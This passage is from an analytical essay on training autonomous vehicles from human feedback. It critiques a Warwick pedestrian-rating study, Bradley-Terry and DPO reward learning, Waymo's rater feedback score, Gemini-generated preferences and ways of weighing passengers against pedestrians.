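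The article also describes the trials inconsistently, since the design allows for five special trials per student but the article elsewhere gives the number as ten. The researchers have published their anonymised data, so anyone can recalculate the tests.

### Did the ratings make the cars better?

Ratings rose while students were choosing the cars. But the experiment had no control group whose ratings left the car unchanged, so we cannot tell whether the choices caused the rise.

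Extra training is one alternative explanation. The researchers made the adjusted cars by training the baseline car further. If the baseline that students met had not received this extra training, almost any adjusted car could have seemed steadier, whichever one the ratings selected. This would produce a jump after the first trial and little change afterwards, which is the pattern the researchers found.

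Regression to the mean is another possible explanation for the improvement. An unusually low first score is partly bad luck, so the next score tends to be closer to average. Luck in individual ratings can't explain much, because it mostly cancels out across 124 people, leaving a standard error of only about 0.07 points in the first average. Bad luck that many students shared would not cancel out, though. The software used just three sets of random starting conditions, and about 75% of drives went from left to right, for reasons the researchers could not identify. If many students first met the car driving in its worse direction, later encounters would have looked better on average. The baseline could also have been one of the worst of the 125 cars, in which case a random choice would usually have been an improvement.

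Familiarity could also have contributed, since students had to learn the keys and what kind of driving to expect. Their ratings of the fixed-reward car stayed steady from block to block, which is evidence against a general drift in how they used the scale. But students could not encounter that car until the seventh trial, well after the jump.

The resets provide the best evidence on this question. Ratings rose significantly between the first and last trial in each of the first two blocks, but not in the last three. Learning the keys is unlikely to explain the rise in the second block, so that rise offers some support for the researchers' view that the system responded to feedback. The later blocks count against that view. The researchers suggest that the cars may have become as good as the menu allowed, but this can't explain why the rise disappeared, because each block restarted from the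 baseline with the same room for improvement as the first. They also suggest that students may have lowered their expectations as they got used to the cars. This would raise the baseline's rating in later blocks and hide any benefit from choosing, but it is hard to reconcile with the steady ratings of the fixed-reward car.

A fairly simple control would have tested whether tailoring a car to one person helps. Half the students could have met cars selected using their own ratings, while each of the others met the sequence selected using a partner's ratings. Both groups would then have had the same cars, extra training and practice. If tailoring helps, students should prefer the cars that respond to their own ratings. With 62 students in each group, the researchers would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 points, which is smaller than the rise they observed. A third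 group, given cars picked at random, would have tested whether the menu contained better cars at all.

### Taking part instead of watching

The study's most useful idea was to have the people who rated the car also cross in front of it. In many studies of human feedback, raters only watch. For example, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Lane Changing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) had people compare video clips of lane changes.

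A clip shows one outcome, while a participant can step out, hesitate or retreat and see how the car reacts. This matters for manoeuvres such as creeping forward, which someone watching from above might consider efficient but a person standing in front of the car might not.

A drawback of having students take part is that no two of them rate quite the same encounter. A student who stays on the kerb until the car has gone still has to rate it, without knowing whether it would have yielded. In many trials the pedestrian stopped or lingered, and the researchers suspect that some students were studying the car, much as a spectator would, rather than crossing naturally.

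The researchers also compared what students said with what they did. They found no sign that students moved more confidently around cars they rated as safe, and they found no one exploiting the cars, which Fox had wanted to check. But students had little to gain from exploiting a car, since they received the same course credit however quickly they crossed, and a collision could not hurt them. Pappas, Siegel and colleagues (2021), in *Game and Simulation Design for Studying Pedestrian-Automated Vehicle Interactions*, found that people behaved realistically enough in a game-like simulator to inform design choices, especially when their actions had consequences. The test would have been more informative if the Warwick students had received a small payment for crossing quickly and lost it after a collision.

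Controlling a pedestrian by keyboard also differs from crossing a real road. The participant sees the whole road from above, so she can judge distances easily and no car looms towards her. Passengers can give feedback under more realistic conditions. *Comfort Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning with In-Situ Human Feedback* (2022) adapts a car's acceleration and braking to what passengers report during the ride, while they can feel the motion.

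Everyone in the Warwick study interacted with the car, so the study does not show that interacting produces better ratings. The researchers proposed a comparison with groups who do not interact with the car, but they do not appear to have published one. One way to do it would be to record each student's encounter and show it to a second student, who would rate the same driving without having controlled the pedestrian.

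### What a safety rating can change

The students rated how safe the car seemed, which can differ from how safe it was. A car that passes smoothly within two pixels of a pedestrian may seem safer than one that weaves on the far side of the road. The published results include ratings but not collisions or the distances the cars kept, so we can't tell whether the better-rated cars were safer.

The difference is greatest where the pedestrian cannot see the car. A child behind a parked van may feel safe until the car appears, so the judgement of someone who knows where both the car and the child are is probably a better guide than the child's own feeling. Asodia, Dagda and colleagues (2025) study such crossings in *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking*. Recorded driving data rarely come with scores for good and bad behaviour, so they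 generate scores meant to reflect human judgement.

The Warwick design protects against the worst confusion between the two kinds of safety, because students' ratings could adjust only the three terms for speed, distance and steering, not the collision penalty. But the ratings could not add anything the researchers had left out. None of the 125 combinations rewarded the car for yielding or for keeping its distance from the pedestrian, so a student who wanted the car to stop and let her cross had no way to ask for it.

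The rating scale is also a problem because only its ends were labelled, as "safe" and "unsafe". The researchers acknowledge that one student's neutral may be another's −1, so they looked for improvement within each person and averaged the results. The software, however, did not adjust for these differences. A harsh rater who gave every car −2 would keep meeting cars with settings of −2, while a generous rater with the same preferences would meet different ones. Asking which of two cars seemed safer would avoid this problem, but it would not show whether either was safe enough.

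Averaging many ratings reduces random error but not any bias the raters share. Lindner (2023), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, summarises an argument that researchers too often treat human feedback as noisy but unbiased, and should model people more realistically. For the Warwick game, such a model might account for students who become more lenient with practice, or who let one bad turn lower all three ratings.

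### One student's car on a public street

Each student's ratings affected only the cars that student met next. That could work for a passenger who uses the same car every day, but a pedestrian may see a particular car once, for ten seconds, and never get to rate it. Cars on a public street therefore need a policy that suits people whose preferences are unknown.

The researchers suggest that data from many people can show which behaviours are generally popular. This is plausible for erratic steering, since hardly anyone wants a car to wander across the road, but less clear for choices on which people differ. If half the students preferred a speed setting of −2 and half preferred +2, the average would be 0, which none of them preferred.

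People may sometimes prefer a compromise. *Warwick trial compares autonomous vehicle driving styles* (Symonds, 2019) describes a separate experiment at the university with 43 passengers in two groups. One driving style aimed for machine efficiency and the other imitated an average human driver. Neither inspired the most confidence, and the results pointed to a blend of the two. A blend of two complete driving styles still has to be tested with people, because it could produce a car that yields only partway.

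The Warwick students were also an unusually narrow sample of the public. The researchers collected no information about protected characteristics such as age or disability, so they cannot check whether different groups wanted the cars to behave differently. The game gave every pedestrian the same top speed, and a student who found a car's position acceptable could always move her figure out of the way at two pixels per step. Someone who walks at half that speed might have given the same position a rating of −3.

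## Rater preferences and conflicting stakeholder interests

Asking people which of two behaviours they prefer avoids a problem that affected the Warwick experiment, where some raters were harsher than others. Preference learning uses these answers to infer a reward, or to train a driving policy directly. The result still depends on whom the developers ask, and they have rarely asked pedestrians.

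### From a comparison to a reward

Suppose raters compare two ways for a car to meet the woman at the kerb. In A it yields early, and in B it rolls slowly through. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired choices, gives each behaviour a reward R and sets the chance that a rater prefers A at

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

The chance that a rater prefers behaviour A to behaviour B is 50% when their rewards are equal and approaches 100% as A's reward rises further above B's. If 80 out of 100 raters choose yielding early, its reward should exceed the alternative's by ln(80/20), or about 1.39. Engineers can train a network to assign rewards that fit thousands of such comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to train a policy that maximises those rewards.

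The 1.39 measures how consistently people choose A, not how much they care. It would be the same whether the 80 were terrified of the rolling car or only mildly annoyed by it.

The car's learned behaviour also depends on who the raters are. Suppose 90% of pedestrians prefer the car to yield early, but only 20% of passengers do. In a pool of 50 pedestrians and 50 passengers, 55% prefer yielding, and the reward difference (the log-odds of that preference) is +0.20. With 30 pedestrians and 70 passengers, only 41% prefer yielding, and the difference falls to −0.36. A car trained on the second pool would roll through instead of yielding, even though neither group's opinions had changed.

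### Training on the pairs directly

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Engineers start from a reference policy, usually one that imitates human drivers, and adjust a copy of it until preferred behaviours become relatively more likely. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, give the quantity that training minimises for each pair:

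loss = −log σ(β [log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − log(π(B)/π_ref(B))])

Here π(A) is the probability that the new policy gives to the preferred behaviour, π_ref(A) is the reference policy's probability, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. The developer chooses β, and a higher value keeps the new policy closer to the reference. The table uses β = 1.

| Policy | Yields early | Rolls slowly through | Loss |
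| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | 10% | 30% | 0.69 |
| One possible result of training | 20% | 15% | 0.22 |
| Another possible result | 5% | 3.75% | 0.22 |

Both results fit the rater's preference equally well, because the odds of yielding rather than rolling through rose fourfold in each. But in the last row the car yields half as often as before. The rest of the probability has shifted to behaviours that nobody compared, which could include driving past at full speed. Developers can guard against this by continuing to train the policy to imitate good driving.

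Yang, Wang and colleagues survey methods that take pairs of behaviours from safety rules, AI models, moments when a human took over from the software, and individual drivers' habits. None of these sources is a person outside the car. Yang, Wang and colleagues also warn that training on pairs achieves little if the two behaviours do not expose a real trade-off.

### Waymo's raters

Waymo has published the most detailed account of how a company collects such judgements. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents 4,021 short recordings of rare and difficult driving situations, including encounters with pedestrians who behave unexpectedly or are hard to see. The dataset is for end-to-end driving, in which one network turns camera images directly into a planned path.

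The raters were trained labellers, but the paper does not give their number or background. They watched each recording and picked the earliest moment when the car visibly had to make a decision. Another model had generated up to 64 possible paths for the next five seconds, and software had narrowed these to a dozen or fewer. The raters chose three, including at least one good one, and scored each from 0 to 10, starting at 10.

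| Fault | Deduction |
| --- | --- |
| Collision, near miss or other danger | 2 |
| Breaking a traffic law | 2 |
| Reacting late | 2 |
| Unnecessary, sudden or overly cautious braking | 1 |
| Inefficiency, such as hesitating or overreacting | 1 |

Raters could deduct more when a path had several faults at once. Without that discretion, a near miss alone would score 8, above the paper's minimum of 6 for a safe and feasible path. Illegally failing to stop for someone at a crosswalk would also score 8. So would a stop the rater thought unnecessary, if the rater counted it as both overcautious and inefficient.

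The criteria don't cover whether the pedestrian felt safe or could tell what the car was doing. The raters are presumably pedestrians too, but their task was to grade the car's path as a driving examiner might.

The viewing tool could also bias raters against yielding. It showed the camera images, a map, and each candidate path alongside the recorded movements of everyone else, which do not change with the path. If the recorded car kept going and the pedestrian waited, a path that yields would show the car stopping for someone who stands still, which looks like unnecessary braking. At the San Francisco crosswalk where Fowler waited to cross, a rater could have marked down the car for yielding.

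### Full marks for rolling through

A new driving model will rarely produce exactly the paths that raters scored, so the rater feedback score compares the model's path with the three rated paths after 3 and 5 seconds. The model's path gets a rated path's full score if it lies within a rectangle around the rated one. At 11 m/s (40 km/h) or more, the rectangle extends 4 metres forwards and backwards and 1 metre to each side at 3 seconds, increasing to 7.2 metres and 1.8 metres at 5 seconds. These distances shrink by half at walking pace.

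Outside the rectangle, the score s decays:

score = s × 0.1^(x − 1)

where x is the error divided by the permitted error, in whichever direction this is larger. A car 50% beyond the limit therefore keeps about 32% of the points. The calculation takes the best match among the three rated paths, averages the results for 3 and 5 seconds, and raises anything below 4 to 4.

The tolerance is useful because there is often more than one sensible way to drive, but it can hide the difference between yielding and not yielding. Suppose the car is 40 metres from the woman and travelling at 30 km/h. Raters give 10 to a path that brakes at about 0.9 m/s² and would stop 2.5 metres short of her, while a new model brakes at only 0.5 m/s².

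| | After 3 s | After 5 s | If it keeps braking at this rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rated path | 20.8 m along | 30.1 m along | Stops 2.5 m short |
| New model's path | 22.8 m along | 35.4 m along | Crosses her path at 20 km/h |
| Permitted difference | 3.4 m | 6.2 m | Not scored |

The new model gets 10 out of 10. It would do so even if raters had also given its exact path a 6, because only the best match counts. The score is too coarse for an ordinary encounter at a kerb, but many of Waymo's recordings involve more sudden events, in which five seconds is long enough to separate a good response from a bad one.

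This matters more once developers train on the score, because if a model can get full marks by braking less, the score gives no extra reward for braking more. Xu, Lin and colleagues report that Poutine, a model that used the rater feedback score as its reward, reached 7.99, the highest result among the entries they describe in detail.

### A model's preferences against people's

Human ratings are expensive, so researchers have tried to replace them. *VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model, instead of human raters. For each scene, a driving model trained by imitation proposed 12 paths. Gemini received five sets of camera images taken a second apart, overhead drawings of the 12 paths, and the car's speed and route. It described the scene, identified risks and chose one path. Pairing that path with each of the other 11 gave 11 preferences for DPO.

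The researchers compared this with DPO on the human raters' preferences, which gave only three pairs per scene. They also measured the average distance between each model's path and the path raters liked best.

| Training | Rater feedback score | Distance from raters' favourite path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original driving model | 7.29 | 3.11 m |
| Gemini's pairs only | 7.44 | 3.79 m |
| Imitating the raters' favourite paths | 7.84 | 3.08 m |
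| Imitation, then human pairs | 8.01 | 2.67 m |
| Imitation, then Gemini's pairs | 8.16 | 2.88 m |

(Another table in the paper gives 3.20 metres for the original model.)

Training on Gemini's preferences therefore produced a higher score for agreement with human raters than training on the raters' own preferences. Xu, Jerfel and colleagues suggest that the model learns more from 11 systematic comparisons than from three noisy ones. That could be right, but the experiment changed both who judged the paths and how many pairs there were. Gemini also judged paths that the driving model had proposed, while the human raters judged paths from elsewhere. Asking people to choose among the same 12 paths would separate these explanations.

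Before any training, Gemini's choices matched the raters' judgements only slightly better than the path to which the driving model gave the highest probability, scoring 7.30 against 7.23. Taking the most central of the 12 paths scored 7.29, so by this measure Gemini's reasoning added almost nothing. However, its choices were closer to the raters' favourite path, at a distance of 2.95 metres compared with 3.19 metres for the most likely path.

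The final gap of 0.15 points could also be partly chance. If the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 2 points across scenes, the standard error over the 479 validation scenes would be about 0.09. The two measures also rank the models differently, since the model trained on human pairs stayed 21 centimetres closer to the path that raters liked best. Most likely, the score rewards staying within broad limits, which a model can learn from many comparisons of any kind. The higher score therefore does not show that Gemini judges what people want better than people do.

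In the paper's example, a jaywalker has nearly finished crossing, and the model trained on Gemini's pairs drives on sooner than the earlier models. The researchers call this more efficient and human-like. They may be right, but nobody asked for the jaywalker's view, and similar driving by a Waymo startled Marc Schreiber.

### "Human-aligned" labels for hidden pedestrians

The word "human" can mean even less than this. To generate rewards for recorded driving, Asodia and colleagues use software that divides each camera image into road, pavement, vehicles, people and so on, then adds up three risk factors:

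- a pedestrian in view, who counts for more on the road than on the pavement
- a zebra crossing, which counts for more if vehicles partly hide it
- a pedestrian who was visible a moment ago and has disappeared.

If the total is high enough, the reward penalises speed near the pedestrian, in proportion to the square of the speed divided by the distance. Otherwise it rewards going faster. A third term always penalises abrupt changes of speed.

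The researchers chose these factors because they resemble what careful drivers look for. To compare the result with human judgement, they had one person mark the unsafe moments in 1,315 images from real driving.

| | Software: unsafe | Software: safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annotator: unsafe | 92 | 226 |
| Annotator: safe | 235 | 762 |

The software flagged only 28.9% of the images that the annotator had marked unsafe. It flagged about a quarter of all images, so flagging the same number at random would have caught about 25% of the ones marked unsafe. Asodia and colleagues call the difference between the two sets of rewards moderate, but both sets use the same formula for speed and smoothness, which makes them look alike even where the judgements of danger differ.

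Some of the disagreement came from the annotator's mistakes. In one image, the annotator missed a pedestrian behind a road sign, but the software flagged them. In another, the software missed a person crossing in plain view, possibly because of the road markings under their feet. A single annotator is a weak standard, but the comparison gives little reason to call the labels human-aligned.

The labels were still useful for training. In the hardest simulated conditions, the best policy completed 91% of its drives and collided in 3%. A policy trained on the same labels with another learning algorithm never collided but ran out of time in 58% of drives, so the same judgements can produce a usable car or one that freezes, depending on the algorithm.

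All three projects used judgements made from the car's side of the encounter. Waymo's raters and the annotator worked from recordings, and Gemini worked from images. None of the judgements came from the pedestrians involved.

### Two policies and three groups

Asking more groups of people would expose conflicts that a single pool of raters hides. For example, passengers, drivers following behind, and pedestrians could each rate two policies from −3 to +3.

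| Policy | Passengers | Following drivers | Pedestrians | Mean | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assertive | +2 | +2 | −2 | 0.67 | −2 |
| Cautious | 0 | −1 | +2 | 0.33 | −1 |

The assertive policy has the better average. The cautious one is better for whichever group likes its policy least.

Averaging counts every group's gains and losses. MIT Media Lab's *Future forward proposal for a system of streets and autonomous vehicles*, which imagines automated vehicles as shared transit, contains an argument for it. If anyone might be riding or walking at a given moment, people could agree to minimise total harm without knowing which they would be doing. But in practice the chances are not equal, because a child walking to school is seldom the passenger and the man with the walking stick is slow at every crossing.

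The average also depends on how the groups are defined and weighted. If older pedestrians count as a fourth group, with the same ratings as other pedestrians, the assertive policy's mean falls to 0 and the cautious policy's rises to 0.75. With the original three groups, the cautious policy has the higher mean once the pedestrians' weight rises from 33% to more than 38%. Adding ratings also treats a passenger's +2 for a quicker trip as cancelling a pedestrian's −2 for jumping back onto the kerb.

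Choosing the policy whose lowest rating is highest protects pedestrians here, but it ignores all the other ratings. A third policy that every group rated −0.9 would beat the cautious one, although passengers and pedestrians would both like it less and following drivers would like it only slightly more. The rule also gives groups a reason to exaggerate, since following drivers would get the assertive policy if they rated the cautious one −3 instead of −1.

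Hard limits avoid some of this bargaining by ruling out certain behaviour regardless of ratings. The Wall Street Journal's *How Will Self Driving Cars Learn to Make Life and Death Choices* (2024) describes fixed rules from Mobileye, a driving-technology company, such as giving right of way rather than taking it and being cautious where visibility is poor. In *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023) propose a formula for the highest speed at which a car can pass a hidden area and still stop for someone who steps out. They want developers to state the formula's assumptions openly.

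Those assumptions matter a good deal. In a simple version, the distance the car covers while reacting and braking must not exceed the distance at which the pedestrian appears:

v × t + v²/2b ≤ d

If the pedestrian appears 10 metres ahead and the car reacts in half a second, the limit is 32 km/h with braking at 7 m/s² and 26 km/h with braking at 4 m/s², as on a slippery road. Somebody has to choose which figure to use, and how likely a hidden pedestrian must be before the limit applies. A limit also does not determine how the car should treat people when several options satisfy it, and both policies in the table might obey every rule.

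Local settings would let a car drive differently outside a clinic than on a main road. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) proposes including stakeholders' competing values when defining the conditions in which a vehicle may operate. This could suit places where many people walk slowly, but a pedestrian who has learned how the cars behave on one street might misjudge them on the next. Residents, commuters and visitors may also disagree about whose needs should take priority on a street.

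Driving style can also depend on the type of car instead of its location. According to The Wall Street Journal, Mobileye's software allows different driving styles, so a sports car might drive more aggressively while a minivan puts the most emphasis on safety. The buyer then chooses how assertively the car drives, and pedestrians have to deal with that choice.

It seems best to start by limiting danger and breaches of right of way, because neither is acceptable no matter how many passengers are satisfied. For everything else, developers should report each group's ratings separately before combining them, and look for policies that reduce the conflict between groups, such as slowing early and stopping well back.

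### Speed past a hidden crosswalk

Value sensitive design addresses conflicts between stakeholders while engineers are still designing a system. The engineers list the people who use the system and those it affects indirectly, work out what matters to each, look for conflicts, and turn the results into specifications. Then they test the design and repeat the process. When a car approaches a crosswalk where a parked truck hides a pedestrian, the passenger is a direct stakeholder and the pedestrian an indirect one.

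In *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, Thornton, Lewis and colleagues (2018) applied a modified version of value sensitive design to driving around pedestrians. They start from three values that human drivers balance (safety, legality and mobility) and expect the public to judge automated vehicles by similar ones. This is a reasonable guess, and interviews with people at a crosswalk could test it. The interviews could also show whether people care about values missing from the list, such as being able to tell what the car will do.

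*Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (Thornton, 2018) describes an early version in detail. The car cannot tell whether someone is crossing behind the obstacle, so its software estimates the probability and updates the estimate with each laser scan. At each step, the software chooses a speed between 0% and 100% of normal speed, based on the car's current speed and position, how much of the scene it cannot observe, and whether it has detected a pedestrian. Engineers call this kind of decision problem a partially observable Markov decision process.

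The values enter through three numbers.

| Event | Points | Value it mainly serves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching the end of the road | +100 | Mobility |
| Moving while a pedestrian is crossing | −50 | Legality and safety |
| Exceeding 6 m/s when no crossing pedestrian is visible | −5 | Safety |

If the software estimates a 20% chance of a hidden pedestrian, the expected penalty for moving is 10 points per step. The point values look arbitrary, and they fail a check like the one Knox and colleagues used. A car that ignored a pedestrian for one step and then finished would score +50, while a car that stayed parked would score zero.

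Thornton simulated the planner, a car with perfect knowledge, and a simple rule that reduced speed according to how much of the scene was hidden.

| Method | Pedestrian hidden | Pedestrian visible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect knowledge | Yielded | Yielded |
| Simple rule | Slowed, sped up again and narrowly missed the pedestrian | Stopped |
| Planner | Slowed to about 2 m/s and got stuck behind the parked vehicle | Barely got around the vehicle, then stopped |

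The planner avoided the simple rule's near miss, but only because it never reached the crosswalk, and Thornton judged it too conservative. Changing the weights might not have fixed this. The steering software planned less far ahead at low speed, so once the car had slowed, it could no longer plan a way around the obstacle. Designing for a value like safety can therefore leave a car stranded because of a part of the system that nobody had associated with that value.

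Thornton, Lewis and colleagues later tested a controller in real time on an experimental car on a closed course. Thornton's thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (2018), reports two rounds of design. It also links duty-based ethics to fixed rules and consequence-based ethics to costs, which is close to the choice between hard limits and averaging. *A Hybrid Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2019) describes a version of Thornton's reward that has separate terms for legality, safety, efficiency and smoothness and accounts for whether the pedestrian is distracted, walking or standing still.

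Naming the values is easier than turning them into driving behaviour. *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions* (2019) used the same kind of planner and produced behaviour ranging from a cautious car that never needed emergency braking to a faster one that always did. It also found the reward difficult to set. Two companies could make the same promises about safety and mobility and put very different cars on the road, so the people affected need to judge how the cars drive as well as the stated values.

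### Why crash dilemmas are a poor guide

The best-known public votes on automated vehicles concern unavoidable crashes. The Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a car should save, collected 40 million decisions. Thapa, Griffith and Rathore, in *Human Preferences in Moral Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, used the Bradley-Terry model to turn some of these votes into weights for two moral theories, one that minimises deaths and one that forbids actively causing harm. They then gave the weights to a simulated agent that could divert a trolley from several people towards one, and it did so every time in the basic version of the problem.

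A vote to save five people over one does not help a car decide whether to yield to a pedestrian at the kerb, or how long its passengers should wait for someone who walks slowly. In that dilemma, someone will certainly die and the agent knows who, whereas a car approaching the kerb can almost always avoid harm and has to weigh a few seconds of delay against a small risk and some discomfort.

The research article in Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* acknowledges that such crashes may also be extremely rare. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* argues that the trolley problem misrepresents how these vehicles are likely to make decisions, and focuses on their objectives and the trade-offs in them. One such trade-off is a 5-point penalty for passing a hidden crosswalk too fast, which affects every trip down that street.

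Dilemma surveys suggest that people's preferences about yielding may depend on whether they are walking or riding. Stanford Magazine describes surveys from 2016 in which respondents approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers for the greater good, but would not ride in or buy one. Similarly, the same person may want cars to stop for her when she is walking, but want her own car to keep moving when she is late for work. A developer who surveys only customers will learn what people want as passengers and miss what they want as pedestrians.
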